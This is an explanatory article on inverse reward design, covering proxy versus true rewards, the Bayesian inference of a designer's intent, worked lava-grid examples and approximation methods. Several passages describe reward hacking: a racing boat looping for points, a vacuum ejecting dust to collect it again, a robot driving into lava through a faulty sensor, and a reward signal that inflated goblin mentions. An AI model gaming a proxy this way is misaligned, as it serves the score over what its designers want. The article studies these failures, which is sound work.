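# Inferring the intended reward from a proxy reward or from human reports of reward

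## Why the reward a designer writes differs from the one she intends

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each situation an artificial agent may end up in, and the agent looks for behaviour that collects as large a total as possible. The designer has to find a function whose highest totals go with the behaviour she wants. This is hard, and what she writes usually captures only part of what she is after. The function is then a *proxy reward*, which stands in for the *true reward*. The true reward would express everything she wants, and she knows it implicitly but cannot write it down in full. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) gave that name to the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy.

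Developers use a proxy whenever they train a system on a score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence at a task, and passing automated tests for working code.

### Decision processes, trajectories and linear rewards

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transitions and a reward function. The transitions give the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. For a robot on a grid, the states are the cells, the actions are steps north, south, east or west, and the transitions specify which cell each step leads to.

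Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term "world model" for a complete description of how the world works, without a reward function. A world model doesn't specify what is good, so the same grid can have a reward for reaching the north corner or a reward for staying out of it.

A rule for choosing actions is a *policy*, and an agent that follows one produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. To score a trajectory, the designer picks some quantities to measure, its *features*: how many cells of dirt the robot crossed, how many of grass, whether it arrived. A *linear reward* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

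r(ξ; w) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, the φs are its features and the ws are the weights. Suppose a designer assigns a reward of −1 to each dirt cell, −3 to each grass cell and +20 to reaching the target. A detour over six dirt cells scores −6 + 20 = 14. A shortcut over four grass cells scores −12 + 20 = 8, so the robot takes the detour. Doubling every weight would double both scores and the robot would still take the detour, so different reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

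Once the features are fixed, the designer can express what she wants only through their weights. If she described terrain by its colour values instead of its type, probably no set of weights would come close to the reward she intends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this limitation of their own method.

### Alice, the robot and the lava

Their running example is an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those terrains. She then writes a reward, based on the system's output, for reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. In the situations she expects, the *training environment*, the robot does what she wants. Later it meets a *test environment* that contains lava. The perception system was never trained on lava, so it produces a meaningless classification.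 The reward function turns that classification into an arbitrary number, and the robot may well drive into the lava.

In a simpler version, the robot can count lava cells correctly, but Alice never thought about lava and left its weight at zero. One route in the test environment crosses two dirt cells and two lava cells. Under her proxy, this route scores −2 + 0 + 20 = 18, which beats the dirt detour at 14. If her true reward gives each lava cell a weight of −50, the same route is worth −2 − 100 + 20 = −82.

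Alice could not have caught this by testing in her training environment. No route there crosses lava, so the lava count is zero on every trajectory, and a lava weight of −50, 0 or +50 would have given identical behaviour however long she watched. She could add a lava term once someone mentions lava, but she would also have to think of everything else that matters, and she cannot list in advance what she has not thought of.

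Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the lava accident a *negative side effect*, a term from a 2016 paper on AI safety problems by Dario Amodei and others. This happens when the designer leaves out something that matters and the agent does damage while pursuing an otherwise correct goal. Their oldest example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to exempt his food and family.

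*Reward hacking* is a different failure, in which the agent scores highly on the proxy through behaviour the designer did not want. For example, a vacuum cleaner might eject dust so that it can collect it again, or a boat in a racing game might circle for points and never finish the race. To model this in Alice's world, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot two sensors that each report the type of terrain. Both are always correct in training, but in the test environment one reports lava as the target and the other reports it as grass.

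As with the missing lava weight, Alice's choice here doesn't change the score of any trajectory in training. The two sensors agree there, so she can put the whole +20 for the target on the first sensor's report, the whole of it on the second's, or 10 on each. The choice matters only when the sensors disagree. If she put all 20 on the sensor that mistakes lava for the target, the robot gets the full 20 for driving into the lava, and it will do so whenever the lava is nearer. This is worse than the case of the missing weight, where the robot crossed lava only on its way to the target.

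People commonly use "reward hacking" more broadly than this model does, to include failures that happen without a move to a new environment. The racing boat found its loop in the same game it trained on. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another failure that arose in training. It traces the growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in OpenAI's models to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI does not call this reward hacking, but Rogero counts it as an instance.

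### The reward design problem

The gap between proxy and true reward can be deliberate rather than a mistake. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treated an animal's reproductive success, or fitness, as the true reward and asked what reward signal evolution should build into the animal to make its fitness high.

Their set-up has an agent with a fixed way of learning, a set R of reward functions it could have, a probability distribution over environments, and a fitness function F that scores a whole lifetime. For each candidate reward function, one lets the agent live and learn in environments drawn from the distribution and averages the fitness it achieves. The candidate with the highest average is the *optimal reward function*. The later journal version, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, puts this as a formula, which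 in slightly simplified notation reads

r_opt = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of an agent that lives with reward r in a randomly drawn environment, and E stands for the average over environments and histories.

In one of the 2009 experiments, the agent lives on a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for each time step it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best gave −0.01 for being hungry, −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and large positive rewards for having eaten, so it penalised thirst even though fitness does not count it. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Performance peaked at 0.04, and functions that made quenching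 thirst too rewarding kept the agent from eating often enough.

Penalizing thirst helps even though the designer only wants the agent to eat. The agent has to drink in order to eat, but it learns by trial and error within a finite lifetime, and the penalty plausibly leaves it less to discover. An agent with unlimited foresight would work out the need to drink without the penalty.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether a reward that differs from the designer's own helps because the agent is limited. They varied how many steps ahead a simulated bird could plan as it looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. The worm could be up to eight steps away, and the designer cared only about how many worms the bird ate. When the worm lay beyond the bird's planning range, a reward for worms alone gave the bird no reason to prefer one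 move to another. Adding a bonus for actions it had not taken recently made it search systematically, and in some cases it then did as well as a bird that used the designer's own reward and planned two steps further. The bonus no longer helped once the bird could plan eight steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from having goals other than its designer's.

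Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take over this framework under the name *reward design problem* and write it with four parts:

- the true reward r*;
- a world model, the environment in which the designer believes the agent will act;
- a set of proxy rewards from which she can choose;
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory once the agent has a particular proxy.

The designer's task is to choose the proxy under which the agent's behaviour earns the most true reward in that world.

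In the earlier work by Singh and colleagues, the agent is limited, and the experimenter searches for a reward as well as she can. They point out that the optimal reward can never do worse in expected fitness than the fitness-based reward, because the fitness-based reward is itself one of the candidates. Inverse reward design instead treats the designer as limited, and she has no such guarantee. She solves her problem only approximately, and she solves it for the world she has in mind, while the robot may be in a different one.

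The older result still shows how inferring a designer's wishes from her proxy reward can mislead. In the grid experiment, a designer who gives the agent the best reward function cares about food and is indifferent to thirst. The function penalises thirst because the penalty leads the agent to keep eating, which is what she wants. An agent that read each weight as one of her values would wrongly conclude that she cares about thirst itself.

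### What may an agent conclude from a proxy?

Inverse reward design treats the proxy reward as an observation about what the designer wants, which the agent interprets in light of the environment she chose it for. This is meant to avoid two errors. If the agent takes the proxy as a complete statement of the true reward, it drives over the lava for 18 points. If it infers nothing from the proxy, it has no reason to prefer dirt to grass.

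The arithmetic for learning from observations is Bayes' rule. One starts with a probability for each hypothesis before seeing the evidence (the *prior*), multiplies it by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true (the *likelihood*), and then divides by the sum of these products over all hypotheses, so that the results add up to one. The result is the *posterior*. For a hypothesis H and evidence D,

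P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Suppose one guest in ten at a conference dinner is a vegetarian. Vegetarians always order the vegetable dish, and the other guests order it one time in five. If a guest orders it, the product for "vegetarian" is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the product for "not vegetarian" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The order therefore raises the probability that the guest is a vegetarian from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.18), or about 36%.

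Now suppose that the kitchen has run out of meat and fish, and the vegetable dish is the only one left. Everyone orders it, so the products are 0.1 and 0.9, and the probability stays at 10%. The guest placed the same order in both cases, so an observer who does not know the menu cannot tell how much evidence the order provides.

For an agent given a proxy, the hypotheses are the candidate true rewards, the evidence is the proxy, and the training environment corresponds to the menu. Alice gave lava zero weight, but her training environment had no lava. A designer who dreads lava could have written that weight as easily as one who does not mind it, so it should leave the agent about as uncertain about lava as before. Her weights on grass and dirt are better evidence, because the environment contained both and ranking them differently could have changed the robot's route. To quantify this evidence,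 the agent needs the likelihood, which here is the probability that a designer with a given true reward would have written this proxy.

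## What a chosen proxy says about the intended reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get this likelihood by turning the reward design problem around, so that the robot starts from the proxy and looks for the true reward. They define *inverse reward design* (IRD) by five things that the robot has at the start:

- a space of candidate true rewards;
- the world model of the training environment;
- the set of proxy rewards the designer could have chosen;
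- the agent model;
- the proxy she did choose, which the robot treats as an approximate solution to her problem.

The answer they look for is a posterior over the candidates, so the robot also needs a prior.

A robot that receives only a file of reward weights cannot make this inference, because it lacks information about where the designer tested the weights and what else she could have written.

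The candidate true rewards don't have to take the same form as the proxies. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer writes only linear rewards, but the true reward can come from any space over which Bayesian inference is feasible. This can work because the robot evaluates the behaviour that the proxy produces as if each candidate were the true reward, and never compares the proxy's weights with the candidate's.

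Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a reward function is useful even if the robot does not take it at face value, because it lets people give instructions that the robot can make sense of. Direct orders can fail at this. Suppose there are three possible actions, with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights on these features make the middle action better than both of the others, so a robot that infers weights from an order and then does whatever scores best has no reason to carry out an order to take the middle action. A proxy reward avoids this problem because the behaviour that is best under the proxy is best under at least one reward, the proxy itself.

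Proxies also help where direct control is impractical. Nobody can work the motors of a seven-jointed robot arm by hand, so people typically set waypoints and leave the movement between them to a controller. Hadfield-Menell treats the series of waypoints as a proxy reward that changes over time.

### What the robot assumes about the designer

The inference depends on four premises about how the designer came to write her proxy.

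*The designer judges a proxy by the behaviour it produces.* She runs the robot, or imagines running it, and looks at where it goes, rather than checking each weight against her values. This premise keeps the robot from treating a useful weight as something she values. The thirst penalty in the grid experiment by Singh and colleagues is one such weight. A robot with an accurate model of the learning agent could work out that the penalty leads to more eating, so a designer who cares only about food would have good reason to include it.

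*She judges that behaviour by her true reward.* Although she cannot write that reward down, she can tell a good route from a bad one when she sees them.

*She considers only the training environment.* In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the proxy she writes depends only on her true reward and the environment she writes it for. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead treats the proxy as an approximation of the true reward and assumes that, given the true reward, it is independent of the environment. Alice's zero weight on lava would then normally be evidence that lava matters little to her, whether or not she had ever seen any. Inverse reward design does not assume this independence, so the same Alice with the same true reward may well write a different proxy for a different environment.

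The designer is more likely to choose a proxy that leads to better behaviour, but she sometimes chooses a worse one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to choose a proxy reward to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment.

Two candidate true rewards could rank everything the robot can do in training the same way, even if, for example, one penalises lava heavily and the other ignores it. A designer with either reward would have preferred the same training behaviours, so she would have tended to choose the same proxies. Her choice is therefore no evidence for one candidate over the other. If the robot assigned one candidate twice the probability of the other before it saw the proxy, it should still do so afterwards.

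Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this even when the proxy matches one of the two candidate rewards, as Alice's proxy does by giving lava zero weight.

### The observation model

To turn the premises into numbers, one needs a formula for the probability that a designer with true weights w* writes a proxy with weights w̃ for a training environment M:

P(w̃ | w*, M) = exp(β × V(w̃, w*)) / Z(w*)

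V(w̃, w*) = E[w* · φ(ξ)], where ξ follows π(ξ | w̃, M)

In the second line, π(ξ | w̃, M) is the agent model, the probability that the robot takes trajectory ξ in the training environment when it runs on the proxy w̃. φ(ξ) is the list of that trajectory's features, and w* · φ(ξ) is its linear reward under the *true* weights. E is the average over the trajectories the robot might take. V is therefore the true reward the designer can expect in training from a robot that runs on this proxy. The proxy's weights affect V only through the behaviour they produce.

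In the first line, exp is the exponential function. If one proxy earns d more true reward than another, the designer is exp(β × d) times as likely to choose it. With β = 1 and d = 2, she is about 7.4 times as likely to choose it. β is the *rationality parameter*. When it is 0, she chooses at random, and as it grows, she chooses the best available proxy more reliably.

Z(w*) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the sum of exp(β × V(w′, w*)) over every proxy w′ that the designer could have chosen. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out its own behaviour under each of those proxies.

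Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M) × P(w*)

Here P(w*) is the prior, and the sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the results still have to be divided by their sum.

The exponential form is one possible model of a fallible designer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that psychologists, economists and AI researchers use it widely, and offer a justification for it. If the robot knows only how far the designer's choices fall short of the best on average, many patterns of choice would fit what it knows. The exponential one has the greatest entropy, meaning it spreads her choices as evenly as the known shortfall allows and so builds in no further assumptions about her. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

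That argument supports the formula when the robot has no other information. It would no longer apply if the robot knew that designers tend to make one particular kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their error model as relatively simple and leave systematic bias to future work.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot can reach its target by two routes in the training environment, which has no lava. Three features describe each route: the number of grass cells, the length in steps and the number of lava cells. The dirt route has features (0, 4, 0), and the shorter grass route has (2, 2, 0).

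The designer has two proxies to choose from, and each leads the robot to take one of the routes for certain. She picks the one that leads to the dirt route. The robot considers four candidates for her true weights, all equally likely at first:

- (−2, −1, 0): she dislikes grass and doesn't mind lava;
- (−2, −1, −10): she dislikes grass and dreads lava;
- (−2, −1, +10): she dislikes grass and wants the robot to cross lava;
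- (0, −1, 0): she cares only about length.

Under the first candidate, the dirt route scores 4 × (−1) = −4 and the grass route scores 2 × (−2) + 2 × (−1) = −6. With β = 1, the likelihood of her choice is

exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) = 0.01832 / (0.01832 + 0.00248) = 0.881

The next two candidates give the same scores, because both routes have a lava count of zero. Under the last candidate, the dirt route still scores −4, but the grass route is better, at −2. A designer with that true reward would have picked the dirt proxy only by mistake, with probability 0.119.

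Multiplying each likelihood by the prior of 0.25 gives 0.220 for each of the first three candidates and 0.030 for the last. Dividing these four products by their sum, 0.690, gives posteriors of about 0.319 for each of the first three and 0.043 for the last. The table also shows the posteriors for two other values of β.

| True weights (grass, length, lava) | Dirt route | Grass route | Likelihood, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 0 | Posterior, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 3 |
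|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1, 0) | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.25 | 0.319 | 0.333 |
| (−2, −1, −10) | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.25 | 0.319 | 0.333 |
| (−2, −1, +10) | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.25 | 0.319 | 0.333 |
| (0, −1, 0) | −4 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.25 | 0.043 | 0.0008 |

The robot is now about 96% sure that the designer dislikes grass, up from 75%, but it is no better at telling apart the three candidates that disagree about lava. If she had picked the other proxy, the robot would have concluded that she probably doesn't mind grass, with the probability of the last candidate rising to 0.711 and the other three falling to 0.096 each.

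With β = 0, the robot regards her choice as random and learns nothing from it, so every candidate stays at 0.25. With β = 3, it regards her as very reliable. A designer who dislikes grass would then choose the wrong proxy only about once in 400 times, compared with once in eight when β = 1, so the last candidate's probability falls to nearly zero. The three lava candidates remain equal at about one third each, and increasing β further never separates them.

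A little algebra shows why. With only two routes, the likelihood of her choice depends on nothing but the difference between their scores, and it simplifies to

1 / (1 + exp(−2β × (w_length − w_grass)))

The lava weight has dropped out. In the limit of a perfect designer, the calculation reduces to one constraint, w_length ≥ w_grass, which means that a cell of grass is at least as bad for her as an extra step. Jeon and colleagues give the general result that, as β goes to infinity, the choice rules out every true reward under which another available option would have done better.

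Under this formula, rewards that rank behaviour alike can still have different likelihoods. The candidate (−4, −2, 0) ranks the two routes in the same way as (−2, −1, 0), but it puts them 4 points apart instead of 2, and the likelihood rises from 0.881 to 0.982 because a designer with more at stake makes fewer mistakes in this model. Two candidates have the same likelihood at every β if their scores for the training behaviours are equal or differ only by a constant. Doubling all the true weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the robot cannot learn the scale of the designer's reward separately from her reliability.

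### The prior on lava

The choice slightly changed the robot's belief about lava, raising the probability of a lava weight of −10 from 0.25 to 0.319. This change comes from the list of candidates, not from any evidence about lava. The only candidate that was indifferent to grass was also indifferent to lava, so when that candidate became less probable, indifference to lava did too.

The effect disappears if the list contains every combination of the two grass weights and the three lava weights. Each of the six candidates then has a prior of 1/6. The three that penalize grass each get a posterior of 0.294, and the three that don't each get 0.040. The total for each lava weight is exactly one third, as before.

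So the robot's view of lava after seeing the proxy is whatever its prior implies. If the prior makes lava probably dangerous, the robot still believes that afterwards, but if the prior leaves out the possibility that lava is dangerous, the inference can't add it. Inverse reward design prevents a zero that the designer never thought about from overriding the prior. Choosing a route in an environment with lava is a separate problem, since several ways of acting are compatible with the same posterior.

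### How the training environment changes the evidence

Suppose instead that the training environment had contained a lava route with features (0, 2, 2), and that a third proxy would have sent the robot along it. The designer still picks the dirt proxy. If she wanted the robot to cross lava, this would be a very unlikely mistake, because the lava route would have scored 18 and the dirt route −4. If she didn't mind lava, she would have passed over a shorter route for no reason. With β = 1 and the original four candidates, the posterior for (−2, −1, −10) rises to 0.830. The candidate that dislikes grass and doesn't mind lava gets 0.111, the one that cares only about length gets 0.060, and the one that likes lava gets almost nothing. The chosen proxy and the robot's behaviour in training are the same as before, so the change in the posterior comes entirely from the added alternative that the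 designer rejected.

The robot learns nothing about lava if every available route crosses the same amount of it. Suppose both of the original routes have to cross the same three cells of lava, and there is no third route. A designer who dreads lava now gets −34 from the dirt route and −36 from the grass route. The difference is still 2, so the likelihood is still 0.881 and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding a fixed amount to the features of every training trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged.

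Dividing by Z(w*) removes whatever the available options have in common. Without this step, the candidate that rewards lava in the example would look overwhelmingly probable, because its score for the chosen route is −4 + 30 = 26, and the exponential of 26 is enormous. But the route she rejected would have collected the same 30 points, so the division cancels them.

A designer can overlook even a feature that does vary. Mindermann and colleagues describe Alice, who designs a flight-booking assistant. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. When she penalises only the price, the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten about overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one. Her proxy shows that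 the nonstop flight was the best on the training list. It gives little information about how she would rank the other flights, and that ranking may determine which flight is best on a new list.

The inference also depends on which proxies were available. If the designer had only one proxy to choose from, she would have picked it whatever her true reward was, and the posterior would equal the prior. If she had three proxies and two of them led to the grass route, a designer who cared only about length would be even less likely to pick the dirt proxy, because either of the other two would give her what she wanted. The posterior for the length-only reward would then fall from 0.043 to 0.026.

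In practice, the robot has to guess which reward functions the designer might have written, because she doesn't choose from a given list. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about these options can make the inference worse.

The inference also depends on how reliably each proxy produces its route, because the designer's choice of proxy reveals less when it gives her less control over the robot. In the example each proxy led to one route for certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use an agent model in which the robot is only approximately optimal and takes a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(w̃ · φ(ξ)). If the two proxies are (−2, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), the robot takes the dirt route 88% of the time under the first and 12% of the time under the second. The designer now chooses between two mixtures of routes, and if she dislikes grass, their expected rewards differ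 by 1.52 points instead of 2. The likelihood of her choosing the first proxy drops from 0.881 to 0.821, and the candidate reward that depends only on length keeps a posterior of 0.068.

### The parallel with language

The argument resembles one that linguists make about conversation. If someone says "some of the apples are red", listeners usually conclude that not all of them are. The sentence would also be true if every apple were red, but a speaker who knew they were all red would normally have said "all". *Pragmatics* is the study of how people interpret words in context, including what the speaker could have said instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw this parallel and describe inverse reward design as a model of pragmatic reward interpretation.

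Some linguists and psychologists model the apple inference with Bayes' rule, and their calculation closely matches the robot's. Suppose "all red" and "some but not all red" are equally likely beforehand, and the speaker can say only "some" or "all".

1. A *literal listener* goes by the dictionary. On hearing "some", he gives each possibility a probability of one half. On hearing "all", he is certain.
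2. A *speaker* picks each sentence in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would then give to the truth. If all the apples are red, "all" counts for 1 and "some" for one half, so she says "some" one time in three. If only some are red, she always says "some".
3. A *pragmatic listener* reasons about this speaker. On hearing "some", he weighs 1 against 1/3 and concludes with 75% probability that not all the apples are red.

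In inverse reward design, the designer is the speaker and the proxy reward is her sentence. The literal listener is a robot that simply maximises the proxy, and the pragmatic listener is a robot that infers the intended reward from her choice of proxy. In this model, the designer chooses her proxy for the behaviour it would produce in the literal robot.

Leaving out "all" suggests "not all", but leaving out a lava penalty doesn't necessarily suggest that lava is fine. Saying "all" would have left the literal listener better informed, so a speaker who could truthfully have said it had a reason to. In a training environment without lava, a lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour, so even a designer who dreads lava had no reason to add one. If the environment includes a lava route that a proxy would send the robot along, such a designer does have a reason to add the penalty,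 so leaving it out is some evidence that the designer doesn't mind lava.

Jeon and colleagues put the two kinds of inference into one framework. In both, a person chooses from a set of options that each correspond to some robot behaviour, and she tends to choose options whose behaviour has higher true reward. When the options are proxies, this gives the observation model above. When they are instructions, the framework is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of pragmatic reasoning. Their example is the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys it literally, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said that.

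*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) extends this to a listener who does not know which situations the speaker had in mind. In the paper's simulations, an expert gives a mushroom forager one piece of advice. She can either name a mushroom to pick or give a description, which assigns a value to a feature, for example that blue mushrooms are worth −2. Her *horizon* is the number of mushroom patches over which she wants the forager to do well, starting with the current one. There are nine kinds of mushroom, 30 possible descriptions and 84 possible patches of three mushrooms.

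An expert with a horizon of one patch, like the designer in inverse reward design, cares about one known environment. Such experts often named a mushroom or exaggerated a feature's value, because even a false description can lead the forager to the right mushroom in the current patch. Experts with a horizon of more than two patches used only descriptions, which were more useful in later patches. A forager who knew the horizon and reasoned about the expert's choice earned more in later patches than one who took her words literally, and the gain was largest when the horizon was short.

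A forager who overestimated the horizon, assuming the expert was thinking of several patches when she was thinking of one, generalised too far and did worse than the literal forager. Alice's robot would make the corresponding mistake if it assumed that she had also considered environments with lava and read her zero as approval. Sumers and colleagues reduced this risk by having the forager infer the horizon along with the rewards, which made his conclusions more cautious. Their experts were simulated, so behavioural experiments are still needed to test whether people choose their words in this way.

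## Computing the inference, and how it differs from learning from demonstrations

The worked examples had two or three proxies, so computing each posterior took only a few exponentials. A real designer can set every weight to any number, so the constant Z(w*), which turns her preferences among proxies into probabilities, has a term for every reward function she could have written.

### Why the posterior is hard to compute

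Let φ̃ be the average features the robot collects in the training environment when it runs on the proxy w̃. If w is a candidate for the true weights, the proxy's expected true reward is w · φ̃, and Bayes' rule written out in full is

P(w | w̃, M) = [exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w) / P(w̃ | M)

This formula divides by two sums. P(w̃ | M) is a sum over the candidate true rewards and is the same for all of them, so it cancels when the robot compares two candidates. Mindermann and colleagues point out that computing it requires no additional planning. Z(w) is a sum over proxies and differs between candidates, so it does not cancel.

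In the two-route example with β = 1, exp(w · φ̃) is exp(−4) for both the candidate reward that penalizes grass and the one that depends only on length. Z is 0.021 for the first candidate and 0.154 for the second, and all the evidence in the example comes from this difference.

The two constants are easy to confuse. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that the integral should run over true rewards, and accepted the formula only after they clarified it.

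Each term of Z(w) requires the robot to solve a planning problem for a different proxy. Statisticians call a likelihood like this *doubly intractable*. Many posteriors have an overall constant that can't be computed, but standard methods don't need it. The Metropolis algorithm, which *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* uses, proposes moves from one candidate to another and accepts or rejects each move based on the ratio of their posteriors, so the overall constant cancels. Here the ratio still contains Z(w) for both candidates, which the robot can't compute exactly.

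The robot's behavior on a given proxy does not depend on which candidate reward is true, so Mindermann and colleagues plan once for each proxy, store a sample of trajectories, and score that sample under every candidate. Even so, to run the exact inference with every reward function available as a proxy, they had to cut the number of reward functions from a million to ten thousand.

### Sampling the proxies

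One approximation in the 2017 paper replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample:

1. Draw N sets of proxy weights, w₁ to w_N.
2. Solve the training environment for each of them and record the features φ₁ to φ_N.
3. For each candidate w, also solve the training environment with w itself as the reward, and record the features φ_w.
4. Use the sum below in place of Z(w).

Ẑ(w) = exp(β × w · φ_w) + exp(β × w · φ₁) + … + exp(β × w · φ_N)

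(The preprint by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prints the term for φ_w without the exponential, and their published version restores it but leaves out β. The definition of Z calls for both.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found by experiment that adding the candidate's own term helped. The two-route example suggests why. Suppose half of all possible proxies lead to the dirt route and half to the grass route, and that the designer is equally likely beforehand to dislike grass or to care only about length. If she picks a dirt proxy, the exact odds that she dislikes grass are about 7.4 to 1. But suppose the robot samples two proxies and both lead to dirt. Without the candidate's own term, Ẑ is 2 × exp(−4) for both candidates, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and the robot learns nothing from her choice.

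With the extra term, the sum for the length-only candidate also contains exp(−2), because a robot optimizing that reward would take the grass route. The odds rise to about 3.1 to 1. This is still too low, but the calculation now accounts for the fact that a designer who cared only about length could have chosen a better proxy. The largest term often makes up most of a sum of exponentials, and optimizing the candidate's own reward is a good way to find a large term.

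*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* leaves this term out and averages over the sampled proxies. Averaging gives the same posterior as summing, because it divides every candidate's constant by the same N.

The sampling method computes N plans once, reuses them for every candidate, and then computes one more plan for each candidate. This is feasible in a small grid world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe planning as the bottleneck and suggest that agent models that plan only approximately might extend the method to complex environments.

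### Treating the proxy as demonstrations

The other approximation borrows from *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), in which the robot watches someone act and infers what reward she was pursuing. In the *maximum-entropy* version of IRL, the robot assumes that a person with true weights w takes trajectory ξ with probability

exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(w · φ(ξ′))

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ in the environment. This has the same form as the model of the designer, but the person now chooses among trajectories, where the designer chose among proxies.

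Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this sum, raised to the power β, as a substitute for Z(w):

P̂(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β × w · φ̃) / [Σ exp(w · φ(ξ))]^β × P(w)

The robot solves the training environment once, using the proxy as its reward, and records the average features φ̃. It then runs IRL as if the designer had given it β demonstrations with those features. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

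The sum over trajectories is usually easier to compute than the sum over proxies, although even a small grid has an enormous number of routes. A route's reward is usually a sum of rewards for single cells, so the robot can compute the sum over all routes by working backwards from the last time step, much as it would to solve one planning problem. It has to repeat this for each candidate, but it never has to plan for the proxies that the designer did not write.

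Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried both approximations in their lava experiments. They measured how often the robot ended up on lava, so the results don't show how close either approximation comes to the exact posterior.

### Adding a constant to every feature

Adding the same list of numbers φ₀ to the features of every training trajectory leaves the exact posterior unchanged, as in the example where both routes crossed three cells of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the same holds for the IRL version, so neither favours candidates that give high rewards to everything.

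The proof takes two steps:

1. Under a proxy w̃, every trajectory's score changes by the same amount, w̃ · φ₀. The robot's ranking of trajectories stays as it was, and so does its behaviour. Its average features go from φ̃ to φ̃ + φ₀.
2. For a candidate w, the numerator exp(β × w · φ̃) is therefore multiplied by exp(β × w · φ₀). Each term in the sum over proxies gains the same factor, so the factor cancels. In the IRL version, each term in the sum over trajectories gains a factor of exp(w · φ₀), which becomes exp(β × w · φ₀) once the sum is raised to the power β, and this cancels too.

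This is appropriate. Whether Alice's software counts the starting cell as a step, for example, is a programming convention, not evidence about what she wants.

It also means that the robot cannot learn the constant in a reward function. Hadfield-Menell said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this caused him trouble in practice. The constant does no harm when the robot compares two plans under the same candidate, because it raises or lowers both scores equally, but it can when the robot compares one candidate's score for a plan with another's.

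### Counting proxies and counting routes

In the two-route example with one proxy for each route, the two calculations agree because the sum over proxies and the sum over trajectories each contain one term for dirt and one for grass. With β = 1, both give odds of about 7.4 to 1 that the designer dislikes grass.

Now give her a third proxy that also leads to the dirt route. She picks one of the two dirt proxies. If she dislikes grass, the exact likelihood of that choice is

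exp(−4) / (2 × exp(−4) + exp(−6)) = 0.468

and if she cares only about length, it is

exp(−4) / (2 × exp(−4) + exp(−2)) = 0.107

The odds fall to about 4.4 to 1. The robot's routes haven't changed, so the sum over trajectories is the same and the IRL odds stay at 7.4 to 1. The table gives some other cases.

| Proxies leading to dirt | Proxies leading to grass | Exact odds | Odds in the IRL version |
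|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 12.4 | 7.4 |

If ten of the eleven proxies lead to dirt, a designer who chose carelessly would very probably end up with dirt, so choosing one of those ten is weak evidence of what she intended. If most proxies lead to grass, she had to pick out an unusual one to get dirt, and her choice is stronger evidence than the IRL version allows.

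The exact calculation may not always be the better one, because it needs the right set of proxies. With continuous weights, its result also depends on the range that the robot thinks she considered. If the robot assumes that she could have set both the grass weight and the length weight anywhere from −10 to 0, half of the possible proxies lead to dirt and the odds are 7.4. If it assumes that the grass weight could have gone down to −20, three quarters of them lead to dirt and the odds fall to about 3.3. The IRL version avoids this guess by assuming that she could choose among trajectories directly, which is false because she chose weights.

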